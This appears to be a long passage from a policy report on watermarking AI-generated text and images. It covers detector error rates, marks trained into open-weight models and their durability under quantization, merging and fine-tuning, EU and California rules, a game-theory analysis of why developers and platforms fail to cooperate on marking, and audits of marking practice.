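Running the detector again on the same text with the same key won't help, because it will compute the same score and a false positive will seem to be confirmed. A second essay by the same student is better evidence. Suppose 1% of students use a chatbot that watermarks its text for all their essays and the rest never do. After one positive result from a detector with textGrain's figures for short passages, the chance that the student is a user is 45%. If a second essay also tests positive, it rises to about 98%. If the second is negative, it falls to about 14%. A second essay can't settle every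 case, because a negative result would also reduce suspicion of a student who used the chatbot only once.

Many disputed results will be correct detections rather than chance errors. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, explains that Anthropic's watermark also appears when someone asks Claude only to correct their grammar, although the AI Act requires no mark for that. The detector then correctly shows that Claude handled the text, but a teacher would be wrong to conclude that Claude wrote it. OpenAI raised a related concern in 2024, that people writing in a second language rely more on such help. Their writing would therefore carry more genuine watermarks, even if the detector made no more mistakes on it than on anyone else's.

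Li told 樊 that a watermark can be a lead in an investigation but can't show how much of a text a person wrote. An institution that accepts this would not punish anyone on a detector's result alone. It would tell the writer which passage it tested, when, and with which detector. It would keep its own copy of the exact text, because the Code restricts what the detection service may store. It would also look at drafts and notes, and check whether its own rules allowed the help the writer used.

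The writer also needs an independent reviewer who can see the score, because a yes or no doesn't show whether the passage barely crossed the threshold or got a score that only one in a thousand unmarked texts would reach. The reviewer should know the error rate for texts of that length, language and subject, since a rate measured on English psychology answers may not hold for a short legal memo in Greek. Giving scores to a few reviewers would add little to the risk of forgery.

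Text watermarks have no outside reviewer yet. People can complain to the authorities about a provider that breaks the AI Act, but that may not help an innocent writer, because a detector can flag them and still meet its stated error rate. Until providers accept outside review, innocent writers have to persuade the school, employer or publisher that accused them.

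## Open-weight models

A detector can find a mark only if something added one when the content was generated. For ChatGPT or Claude, the developer's servers add the mark. Users run an open-weight model on their own computers and choose the software around it, including any that adds marks.

### Why the developer can't guarantee the mark

SynthID-Text's watermark comes entirely from the software that draws each token, which is separate from the model. Someone who downloads the weights can replace that software with a program that draws at random. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) concludes that watermarks of this kind can't protect an open-weight model.

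The developer of an open-weight model can supply marking code with it, but can't make anyone run the code. Image watermarks that an encoder adds to the finished picture therefore depend on users choosing to apply them. Signed manifests are even harder to support, because the developer can't safely include its signing key in the download.

"Model watermark" can also mean a mark that identifies the model itself rather than the content it produces. Some methods hide a pattern in the weights, or train the model to give an odd answer to a secret question, so that a developer can recognise a copy of its model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also describes ways to compare models' weights to work out which model another descends from. These techniques can help a developer enforce a licence, but a fact-checker can't use them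 to find out where a paragraph came from.

To mark content from an open model without relying on its users, the developer has to change the weights so that the model produces certain words or pixel patterns more often. Any ordinary software that runs the model will then produce marked output.

### Marks trained into the weights

One approach is to train a model to imitate a watermarked version of itself, which researchers call distillation. GaussMark, introduced by Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, needs no training. It adds a small random number to each weight in one layer of the model, and the list of these numbers is the secret key. To test a text, the detector works out how it would have to adjust those weights to make the model more likely to write that text. With *k* for the key, *d* for the direction of the adjustment and *σ* for the standard deviation of the random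 numbers:

Score = (*k* · *d*) / (*σ* × |*d*|)

The score measures how closely the key and the direction agree. It follows a standard bell curve for text written without the marked model and tends to be higher for text from the marked model. In tests on three small models, the marked versions did about as well as the originals on language and maths problems.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) adds a watermark by changing only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into word probabilities. The words the changed layer favours depend on the subject and are similar for sentences with similar meanings, so the watermark survives paraphrasing better. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector still found 91% of passages from one model and 79% from another after a different model had paraphrased them.

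OpenStamp's detector compares how likely a text is under the marked and the original weights, so the developer has to keep the original weights secret and can't use the method on a model whose original weights are already public. Bakshi and colleagues also acknowledge that typical scores for unmarked text vary with its source, so a threshold tested on news articles may wrongly flag more than 1% of student essays.

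For images, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes Stable Signature, which retrains the part of a generator that produces the final pixels so that every picture contains the same hidden code. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) compares Stable Signature with a newer method. In both methods, training harder for detection eventually made the mark easier to detect in unedited pictures but less likely to survive editing.

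### How ordinary changes weaken the mark

People usually modify open models. They quantize a model by storing each weight with fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware, or prune it by setting some weights to zero. They fine-tune it by training it further on their own material, and merge it with other models by averaging the weights. Gloaguen and colleagues made each of these changes to watermarked versions of Llama 2, a Meta text model. They then generated 100 passages of 200 tokens from each version and set the detector's false-positive rate at 5%.

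| Change to the model | GaussMark passages found | Distilled watermark passages found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 95–99% | 98–99% |
| Pruning of 20% or 50% of weights | 91–98% | 98–100% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 68% | 50% |
| Merge weighted 70% towards the original | 33% | 17% |
| Limited fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 96% | 99% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 66% | 55% |
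| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 48% | 35% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 29% | 22% |

Most watermarks in this study survived quantization and pruning almost intact, although Casper and colleagues cite it as evidence that these changes, as well as merging and fine-tuning, can make watermarks undetectable. The finding matters because many people who run a model at home use a quantized copy and change nothing else. Casper and colleagues are right that researchers lack standard tests for several changes in a row, such as fine-tuning followed by quantization.

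Merging seems to weaken GaussMark simply by diluting it. An even merge with the original model halves each random number in the key, so it should also halve the average score. At a 5% false-positive rate, the score threshold is 1.64, and a 99% detection rate implies an average score of about 3.97. If that average is halved, the detection rate should fall to 63%. It should fall to 32% when the merge is weighted 70% towards the original, and to 11% when it is weighted 90%. The measured rates were 68%, 33% and 10%.

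A diluted mark is therefore harder to find but still there. After an even merge, a detector would need a passage about four times as long to gather the same evidence. That might be practical for a long report but not for a social media post.

Detection falls further at stricter thresholds. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a newer Llama model with a false-positive rate of 1%. GaussMark detection fell from about 89% to 34% after an even merge. Fine-tuning models with distilled watermarks for German or maths reduced detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other text.

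Fine-tuning can also weaken a watermark more in one kind of text than in another. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked models to follow instructions, as developers do when they turn a basic model into a chatbot. OpenStamp's detector still identified every news-style passage, but only 70% of answers to instructions. For GaussMark the figures were 78% and 30%, and for a distilled watermark 95% and 9%. A test on news-style text alone would therefore have missed most of the damage to answers, the text people are most likely to copy from a chatbot.

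Better training can make watermarks last longer. Scharff and colleagues repeatedly mixed the model with its unmarked original during training and adjusted it so that the mixture still produced marked text. In one common type of merge, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points compared with ordinary distillation. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small model on marked text from the start. After later fine-tuning on maths, their detector found 91% of its general text at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 48% for a model that had learned the watermark briefly at the end of training. Neither approach fully protected the watermark, and nobody has shown that the second works on a large modern model.

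It is less clear whether fine-tuning removes image watermarks. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute on sexual abuse imagery, describes existing research on this question as mixed.

### What the EU asks of model developers

Only the model's developer can put a mark into the weights before anyone else has a copy. But Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act regulates AI systems, and under the Act a set of weights is not a system on its own, so the company that builds a chatbot or image generator on the model has to mark the output. Using an open-source model doesn't exempt that company, because the Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems excludes those covered by Article 50.

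In the EU, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) included several firm commitments for model developers as well. Most had become voluntary by March 2026. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) says the drafters made voluntary anything they judged to go beyond the Act.

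| | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in open weights | Signatories will build them in during training | No separate commitment |
| Marks at model level generally | Signatories will add them before release | Signatories are "encouraged" to add them |
| Detection that needs no mark | Model developers will provide it | Optional |
| Ban on removing marks | In the usage policy, terms or documentation | For open licences, a notice in the documentation is enough |

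The first draft's glossary described the security of the marks it proposed for downloadable models as "inherently limited", because the key has to come with the model in some form. Under the final Code, a company that relies on its model supplier's marks is still responsible under the Act for its own product's output.

The company that runs the model is a sensible place for the main duty, because it can use any watermark it likes and sign manifests with a key on its own server, whether or not the weights are public. The duty does little about people who run a model privately on a home computer. Unless a watermark is built into the weights, their output will have one only if they choose to add it.

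### Licences and hosting sites

Since 2 August 2026, a developer covered by California's AI Transparency Act that licenses a generator to another company has had to require that company, by contract, to keep the generator able to add the hidden disclosure. If the developer learns that the licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the generator.

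These rules suit a commercial contract between two companies but fit badly with standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, whose copyright grant is irrevocable. A developer that has released an image model under Apache 2.0 can't withdraw permission from a user who removes the marking code. To do that, it would need a custom licence, and many people would no longer consider the model open source. The EU drafters avoided this problem by asking only for a notice in the documentation.

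It is also unclear which open developers California's rules cover. The threshold is more than a million monthly users, but developers can't count the people who use downloaded copies. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face. Downloads don't measure users, though, because one person may download a model many times and a company may serve a million customers from a single download. California's law doesn't cover gpt-oss-120b, which generates only text, but developers of open image models would face the same problem.

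From 1 January 2027, California will forbid sites that host downloadable generators from knowingly offering any that don't add the required disclosures. A site could easily act on a model whose description says it adds no marks, but checking every upload would be much harder. According to Casper and colleagues, tracing the ancestry of models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and current methods can't handle merged models. Because the ban applies only to sites that knowingly offer such models, they don't have to check every upload, but they also have a reason not to.

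A mark in the weights doesn't fully solve the hosting site's problem either. California requires the disclosure to convey the time of creation and a unique identifier, but a method like Stable Signature puts the same code in every picture. The site would also need to host software that writes the disclosure. The law is unclear on whether a model complies if it comes with such software but also runs without it.

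Mai and colleagues describe practical limits to both approaches. A developer can require people to give contact details and accept a usage policy before they download a model. This records who downloaded the model but doesn't control what they do with it. If a hosting site removes a model, people can still share it through private forums and file-sharing services.

The platform where content appears is the only one of these parties that can act on output from every model, including output that nobody marked. It can read whatever marks remain and ask uploaders whether they used AI, as India requires of the largest platforms. If the content is unmarked and the uploader lies, the platform can rely only on software that guesses from traces of generation.

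### What open developers do

Black Forest Labs, Mistral and Meta, which signed the EU Code, have released models that people can run without marking the output. So have Alibaba and Moonshot, which did not sign it.

Black Forest Labs treats its hosted and downloadable models differently. When it released the image model FLUX.2 in November 2025, its paid service signed pictures with C2PA metadata. For the downloadable version, it provided example code that adds a watermark, but users can skip that step.

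Mistral has a text watermark and detector called TextOrca. If TextOrca works during generation, as SynthID-Text does, it won't mark text from copies of Mistral's models that other people run. Meta marks images from its own AI tool. Its usage policy for Llama forbids users from passing off the models' output as human work, but the policy doesn't put a mark in the text.

Alibaba released its Qwen3 text models and Wan video models under Apache 2.0, which does not require anyone to mark output. China's labelling rules apply to Alibaba's online services there, but not to a copy of Wan on someone's computer in Spain. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Developers can therefore attach conditions to open releases, although Moonshot used this one to get credit for its model and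 did not require anyone to mark the text.

Researchers' choices of test models also suggest that marks in released weights are rare. Bakshi et al. and Scharff et al. treated models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba as unmarked and added watermarks themselves. Casper et al. looked for methods of identifying models or marking their output in the technical reports on Qwen3, Wan and an earlier FLUX model, and found none mentioned. They caution that a developer may use a technique without reporting it.

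### Do open models make marking pointless?

Sceptics of marking can point to open models and argue as follows:

1. Anyone can download a model that is good enough to deceive people.
2. Whoever runs it can leave out the mark or remove it.
3. People who want to deceive others will therefore use such a model.
4. Marking is worthwhile only if it catches those people.
5. So marking is pointless.

Good open-weight models are clearly available. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts them less than a year behind the leading closed models, and writing a fake product review doesn't require the best model. The evidence on durability also supports the claim that people can remove marks. Even marks in the weights fade when people modify a model for other reasons, so they are unlikely to survive a deliberate attempt to remove them.

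Deceivers may not all switch to open models, because running one takes some skill and suitable hardware, and many people who misuse AI don't bother. Mai and colleagues cite a report that websites for making fake nude images of real people receive more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Those visitors chose a ready-made service over running a model themselves. Authorities can pursue the operator of such a service, although an operator who already ignores the law on abuse images is unlikely to obey a rule on watermarks.

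The argument's weakest point is its assumption that marking must catch deceivers to be worthwhile. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 AI-made pictures come from services that mark them and 50 come from privately run models. Forty of the pictures are meant to deceive, 20 from each source, and 80% of marks survive until a viewer sees the picture. Viewers then see marks on 760 pictures, including 16 of the 40 deceptive ones. If every deceiver switches to a private model, viewers see marks on none of the deceptive pictures but still see them on 744 of the 1,000. Marking would no longer help catch fraud, but viewers could still learn how most AI pictures were made.

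That example assumes that most AI content comes from a few large services, which is one of the main replies to the sceptics. The assumption is plausible, since these services are easier to use and need no special hardware, but nobody can measure the share directly because developers can't track their models once people download them. The reply also covers services that run open models, since a company that offers Qwen or FLUX through a website can mark the output just as OpenAI does.

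Another reply is that most people keep default settings. This is a good argument for marks in the weights, which survive quantization and don't depend on the user's choice of software. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models (2023)* suggests putting such marks in finished chatbots, which users have less reason to fine-tune. The argument is weaker for optional marking code, because people who run a model through another program don't get the default marking. Once someone uploads an unmarked version, others can download it as easily as the original. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

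A third reply is to authenticate genuine recordings instead. An open image model can't produce a valid camera signature without a stolen key or a flaw like the one in Nikon's Z6 III, so a news agency can check a signed photograph whichever AI models exist. Bengio and colleagues also list verifying human-made content as a use of these tools. But this doesn't help with unsigned recordings or with text such as a student's essay.

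With open models available, a missing mark therefore can't prove that a person made something, and it was already weak evidence of that. A mark that is present can still be useful. Mai and colleagues give the example of police who find a watermarked abuse image on a seized device. The mark shows which model made the image and, with other evidence, can help police establish whether the suspect created it or only downloaded it.

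### Could marking rules shut out open developers?

The opposite worry is that strict marking rules would leave only closed models on the market. A law requiring developers to guarantee that every copy of a model marks its output would effectively ban open releases, because no known mark survives all the changes people make. Article 50(2) avoids such a ban with its feasibility clause, and the Code's drafters moved further away from one when they dropped the commitment on open weights.

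A duty to include a mark by default would be much easier to meet. Scharff and colleagues trained their durable watermark into a model with 8 billion weights in about six hours on eight graphics processors, or about 48 processor-hours. Ordinary distillation took four hours on four processors, or 16 processor-hours. A university group could afford 48 processor-hours. Marking a model a hundred times larger would cost far more, but its developer would already have spent much more than that on training it.

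OpenStamp also makes a model less open, because the developer has to withhold the original weights and run the detector. Users then depend on the developer for checks, much as they do with a closed model. The developer could publish the original weights, but then anyone could use the unmarked model.

Making hosting sites liable could also hurt small developers. A site that can't tell whether an obscure model adds the right disclosures may find it safer to remove the model than to investigate. Large developers can respond with documents and lawyers, but a volunteer who has fine-tuned an image model for medical drawings may give up. California's "knowingly" test reduces this risk, but a cautious site might still remove a model after a complaint.

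Some developers might avoid markets with strict marking rules. In 2024 Meta withheld the licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation there. Marking rules were not the reason, but a developer that objected to them could do the same. People in the EU would probably still find copies, and no contract would require them to keep the marks.

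Losing open models would also make marking itself harder to check. Nemecek and colleagues, for example, needed open-weight models for their tests of SynthID-Text.

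## Why developers and platforms do not cooperate

Many provenance marks are missing because companies that could add or preserve them have commercial reasons not to. Game theorists call it "defection" when someone gains by breaking an arrangement that would benefit everyone if all kept to it.

A developer defects by not marking its output, or by marking it so weakly that detectors usually miss the mark. Weak marking can be more tempting than none. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argues that a company improves its reputation by announcing a watermark, even if it discloses no details and nobody can check how well the mark works. A strong watermark costs more because the company also has to protect the keys and control who uses the detector.

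A platform fails to cooperate when it strips a manifest, or keeps the manifest but shows viewers none of its information. Either choice saves work and avoids arguments with the people who post. In 2024 Meta renamed its "Made with AI" label "AI info" after photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs with minor edits.

Users defect by moving to a tool that doesn't mark its output. Developers that expect this have a reason to defect first.

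### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B sell similar chatbots, and each decides whether to mark its text without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show each developer's gain or loss compared with a market in which neither marks its text.

| | B marks | B does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| A marks | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −5, B gets 3 |
| A does not mark | A gets 3, B gets −5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

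Two competing developers, A and B, both gain if both mark their output, perhaps because the public trusts them more and they can keep AI-written text out of their training data. If only A marks its output, users who dislike the mark move to B.

If B marks, A gets 2 by marking and 3 by not marking. If B does not mark, A loses 5 by marking and nothing by not marking. A therefore does better by not marking in both cases, and so does B. Both end up with 0, although they could have had 2 each by marking. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties' sensible individual choices leave both worse off.

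Now suppose an authority imposes a fine of *F* on any developer that doesn't mark. Marking becomes A's better choice under these conditions:

- If B marks: 2 > 3 − *F*, so *F* must be more than 1.
- If B does not mark: −5 > −*F*, so *F* must be more than 5.

Neither developer marks its content if the fine is below 1. If the fine is above 5, each does better by marking, regardless of what its rival does. If it is between 1 and 5, the outcome is stable whether both mark or neither does, because neither developer gains by changing its choice alone.

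In that middle range, A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If *p* is the probability that B marks, A should mark when:

2*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 3*p* − *F*, or *p* > (5 − *F*)/4

A has to be more than 75% sure that B will mark if the fine is 2, but only 25% sure if the fine is 4. A believable promise from a rival can therefore replace part of the fine. The EU Code's public list of signatories may help because each company can see which competitors have committed.

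The *F* in these formulas is the fine a developer expects to pay, on average. If the authority catches only one in five developers that don't mark, a fine of 10 has the effect of a fine of 2. At that rate, the fine would have to be more than 25 to make marking the better choice in every case.

### What the game leaves out

Real developers decide repeatedly whether to mark. If B stops marking, A can stop too, and that threat may keep both of them marking without a fine. B would get 3 this year by stopping and 0 every year after, instead of 2 every year. It does better to keep marking if it values next year's profit at more than a third of this year's. But this works only if A can tell whether B still marks. For text, A would need access to B's detector, which B has little reason to give a competitor.

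The game also has only two players. In a market with ten developers, a single one that doesn't mark can attract dissatisfied users from the other nine. Regulators can't fine some providers, such as an anonymous group that runs an open-weight model from a country that won't cooperate. Suppose such a service takes enough users to lower A's and B's payoffs by 3 each when both mark, leaving each with −1. A large fine could still make A and B mark, but both would be better off with no rule and would share a reason to lobby against it.

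Finally, the loss of 5 for marking alone is an assumption. The actual loss depends on how many users care about marks and how easily they can switch. OpenAI and Anthropic have provided some evidence on both.

### OpenAI's unused text watermark

OpenAI had a text watermark in 2024 and chose not to release it. The watermark was 99.9% effective and resistant to simple paraphrasing, according to internal documents that Search Engine Journal cites in its summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI acknowledged that people could easily get around it by having another AI model reword the text.

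The company had also surveyed people and found strong worldwide support for AI detection tools, but almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it added a watermark. The Wall Street Journal reported that the question assumed a rival did not add one, the case where A marks alone.

The survey doesn't show how much business OpenAI would have lost. If 30% of users, each with average use, had cut back by a tenth, total use would have fallen by 3%. If they had cut back by half, it would have fallen by 15%. People often say they will leave a service and then stay.

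OpenAI also gave reasons unrelated to competition. It warned that even a low false-positive rate would produce many wrong accusations if people checked enough text. So the survey alone can't explain the decision.

OpenAI began marking text in October 2026, two months after the EU's legal duty took effect, and made the mark a default only in the EU. By then it had a new method, textGrain, but this still has trouble with short and edited text. Technical doubts would have applied equally in Europe, so the legal duty seems to have stopped OpenAI from holding back, and those doubts don't seem to have been the main obstacle.

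### The protests of August 2026

Anthropic's experience is a test of what happens to a company that marks its output when some rivals don't. In the week of 10 August 2026, it announced that new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide. Users could not turn the watermark off.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek and colleagues) describes a quick reaction, including online discussions with thousands of participants. A tool that was supposed to remove the watermark collected more than ten thousand stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

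凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report, says dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions over Anthropic's watermarking plan. Business Insider interviewed four of them, including Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and had a plan that starts at $100 a month. Villarroya worried that original writing would carry the watermark even if Claude had only translated it or corrected its spelling, and was moving to Cursor and Grok for coding. Grok's developer, xAI, has not signed the provider section of the EU Code.

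These users behaved as the game predicts, but there may have been very few of them. Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not increased since the announcement. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that people regularly claim on X to be cancelling AI subscriptions, and that some who did so that week also cited an unrelated news story about the chief executive's family. If 100 people had cancelled a $100-a-month plan, Anthropic, which had 300,000 business customers in September 2025, would have lost $120,000 a year.

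Anthropic has an interest in playing down its losses, and a first-week figure can't include people who left later or never signed up. Still, the company kept watermarking text, and by early December its list of models with text watermarks had 19 entries, including several released before the law required marking.

If a developer loses 0.5 rather than 5 by marking its content when its rival does not, any fine above 1 makes marking the better choice whatever the rival does. The evidence from Anthropic suggests the loss is small, though most of that evidence comes from the company itself.

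The protests may also have been larger than necessary. Some users complained that the watermark was useless because it was easy to remove, while others complained that nobody could escape it. Nemecek and colleagues attribute this confusion to users having no way to check Anthropic's assurances, which left them to assume the worst. A developer might therefore lose fewer users over watermarking if it published matched outputs with and without the watermark.

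### Marking worldwide or only in Europe

Anthropic marks text from supported models wherever it offers Claude, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The United Nations University describes this worldwide scope as a choice, not a legal obligation. Anthropic explained that it didn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region" and would keep looking at other approaches, so the worldwide mark may not be permanent.

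This choice imposes the mark on people whose governments never asked for it. Gizmodo quotes a user who asked why someone outside the EU should have to watermark work made with a paid subscription.

OpenAI watermarks text by default only in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and only in the EU. The company said the regional launch gave it room to learn from real use. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, notes that OpenAI has not said whether the watermark will become a default worldwide. Even within the EU, the watermark covers only "eligible" output, and Rijo found nothing in OpenAI's documents explaining what makes output eligible.

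In the United States, Claude marks its text and ChatGPT usually doesn't. An American who dislikes the mark can switch to ChatGPT, while a user in Ireland gains much less by switching. If marks drive people away, Claude should lose users to ChatGPT faster in the United States than in the EU. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures that would show this, and differences in price or quality between the two markets could hide the effect.

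OpenAI's approach carries less commercial risk but leaves a larger gap, because text crosses borders easily. Suppose a newspaper in Dublin receives 1,000 reader comments written with ChatGPT, 600 from people in the United States and 400 from people in the EU. Even a perfect detector could find only the 400 from the EU. If current Claude models had written the comments, all 1,000 would carry a mark, although many would be too short for a detector to find the mark.

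A company's willingness to mark its content worldwide also depends on whether its rivals do the same. If Anthropic finds a reliable way to limit its mark to Europe, OpenAI's example gives it a commercial reason to do so.

### What audits found

Before the EU's duty began, governments relied mainly on promises. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments mentioning watermarking from seven leading AI companies, and eight more joined later. Two years later, most image generators still didn't mark their output properly.

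Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Missing the Mark*, examined 50 widely used image-generation systems and found adequate machine-readable marking in 19 (38%) and adequate visible labelling of deepfakes in nine (18%). The true share with hidden marks may be somewhat higher, because outsiders can't detect a watermark that its owner hasn't disclosed. The audit also counts systems, not pictures. Since the largest services produce far more pictures than obscure apps do, the share of marked pictures could differ a good deal from 38%.

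Platforms then lose many of the marks that developers do add. The Washington Post's test on eight platforms used only one Sora video, so it can't give a reliable failure rate. In a larger test by Indicator in 2025, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube correctly labelled about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts.

LinkedIn and Pinterest reached 67% in Indicator's smaller test of March 2026, but that test used different material from the earlier one, so comparing the two can't show how much any one platform improved.

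Viewers see a label only if the generator marks the picture and the platform shows the mark, so losses at the two stages multiply. If all 50 generators produced equal numbers of pictures, and platforms labelled 30% of the marked ones, viewers would see a label on about 11% of all the pictures. That share would rise only to 30% if every generator marked its pictures, or to 38% if every platform showed every mark but the generators didn't change. Developers therefore gain little from marking while platforms leave most marked pictures unlabelled, and platforms gain little from reading marks that most generators don't add.

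It is harder to tell whether platforms fail on purpose. Meta, for example, gains nothing when Instagram misses marks from Meta's own AI tool, so neglect is a likelier explanation than rivalry. The effect on viewers is the same, but neglect should be easier to correct because the platform has no large profit to protect.

### Why rivals adopted SynthID

Developers have cooperated more readily on images, video and sound. Nvidia adopted Google's SynthID in 2025 for video from its Cosmos models. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, have adopted it too. OpenAI, which competes with Google more directly than any of them, began adding SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July.

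OpenAI could have used its own technology, since it had already put visible watermarks on Sora videos and an audio watermark in its Voice Engine. It chose SynthID so that files would still carry a signal if they lost their C2PA metadata, which makes OpenAI less dependent on platforms' willingness to preserve that metadata.

The game's assumptions also fit images less well than text. Many people submit AI-written text as their own work, and some former Claude users admitted that they didn't want clients or teachers to detect it. Fewer people have that reason to avoid a mark in an image. If a developer loses almost no users by marking images when its rivals don't, it faces no dilemma and doesn't need to wait for them. OpenAI announced its image watermark ten weeks before the EU's duty began and mentioned no regional limit. With the duty so close, however, the announcement doesn't show what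 the company would have done without it.

A shared watermark makes coordination easier. Developers that adopt it do not have to design and test their own, and a platform can support one technology instead of five. Each public adoption also gives the remaining developers more reason to expect that others will watermark their output, which matters when a fine alone is too small an incentive.

Adopting the same technology doesn't automatically give people a common detector. In May, OpenAI said it aimed to support verification across platforms "in the upcoming months", but its public tool still checks only for OpenAI's own marks.

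Adopters also come to depend on Google, which could raise the price, stop supporting the watermark or give its own products new features first. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement who holds the keys or whether it could still detect its old watermarks if the partnership ended.

A shared method can also fail everywhere at once. Suppose five developers produce equal amounts of content, and each watermarking method has a 10% chance each year that someone will find an easy way to remove its marks. On average, developers lose 10% of their marks a year whether they share a method or not. But the chance of losing all the marks in the same year is 10% with one shared method and one in 100,000 with five independent ones. A small company's own watermark may, however, get less testing and break more often.

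Because Google has published SynthID-Text, Anthropic can run its own version with its own key and detect its own watermarks without asking Google. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let other developers do the same with that method. Sharing a published method with separate keys keeps much of the saving in design costs and leaves each developer in control of its own detector. However, it does not limit the damage if someone breaks the method.

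### Fines and shared tests

OpenAI's change of course suggests that legal duties work on large companies with business in Europe. Whether the EU's maximum fine is high enough depends on how much a company would lose by marking its content. A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If marking content when its competitors do not would cost it 2% of turnover, or €200 million, the fine deters it only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of paying the full amount.

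A larger fine can also fail if the authority fines only developers that add no mark at all. A developer can then add a mark that almost never survives editing, keep its users and pay no fine. The next table shows A's payoffs when B doesn't mark properly.

| Rule | A marks properly | A marks weakly | A does not mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine of 6 for having no mark | −5 | 0 | −6 |
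| Fine of 6 for failing a common test | −5 | −6 | −6 |
| Fine of 3 for failing the test, contracts worth 3 for passing | −2 | −3 | −3 |

Proper marking is A's best choice only under the last two rules, and both require a test that can distinguish a strong mark from a weak one.

A developer that chooses its own watermark test can choose an easy one. In a 2025 paper, Nemecek and colleagues used the open-source SynthID-Text to mark a Google model's answers to five prompts. The detector found the mark in four of the original answers, but in none after another model had paraphrased or summarised them. Five prompts are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but the results illustrate how the same watermark could pass a test on untouched text and fail one that includes paraphrasing.

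The same paper proposes a shared library of tests. These would include paraphrasing, misspelling, summarising and translation for text; compression, cropping and colour changes for images; and background noise and pitch changes for audio. Developers would submit their systems through a common interface, and a public registry would record the results. A company worried about its secrets could offer access to a detector or a cryptographic proof instead.

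Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday would have NIST, the US standards agency, certify the results. They would have a consortium maintain the tests because they think NIST updates its work too slowly. This arrangement would be weak if developers dominated the consortium, because they would then set the tests for their own systems. Including researchers who specialise in removing watermarks would help, and the paper recommends accepting contributions from them.

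Standards are also slow to produce and easy for politicians to abandon. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI assigned work on watermarking to NIST, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025. The paper argues that such reversals make companies reluctant to invest in systems that the next government may not want.

### Buying rules and default display

Governments and large companies can reward marking by buying from developers that do it. In the game, a contract worth 3 for marking affects a developer's choice as much as a fine of 3 for not marking. Buyers can do this even where no law requires marks, and OpenAI's opt-in watermark for business customers already lets them demand marked text anywhere.

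Buyers may not want to require marking, though. A ministry would have to accept an AI mark on its own letters even when officials wrote most of the words. Consultants who sell reports to clients may prefer tools that don't mark their output, and their spending would reward the developers of those tools. Procurement is therefore more promising for images, and for public bodies that have already decided to disclose their use of AI.

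Browsers and phones could instead show provenance to everyone by default. This would help most where platforms are the problem, because a browser with a detector can look for a watermark in the displayed picture even if the platform ignores it. Camera makers would also benefit, because their customers usually want people to see that a photograph is authentic.

Default display has the opposite effect on AI developers. Few users care about a hidden mark, but more would leave a generator if every phone showed a notice on its pictures. In the game, if the loss from marking alone rose from 5 to 8, the fine would have to rise above 8. Browser makers can't offset this with warnings about unmarked pictures, because most genuine pictures are unmarked too. Default display therefore works better once a law binds the main developers than as a substitute for such a law.

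Browser makers would also have to choose which watermarks to detect. Google makes SynthID as well as Chrome and Android, and could add its own detector to Chrome and Android more easily than anyone else's. If Chrome detected only SynthID, developers that wanted platforms and regulators to notice their watermarks would have a strong reason to adopt SynthID, and would depend on Google even more.
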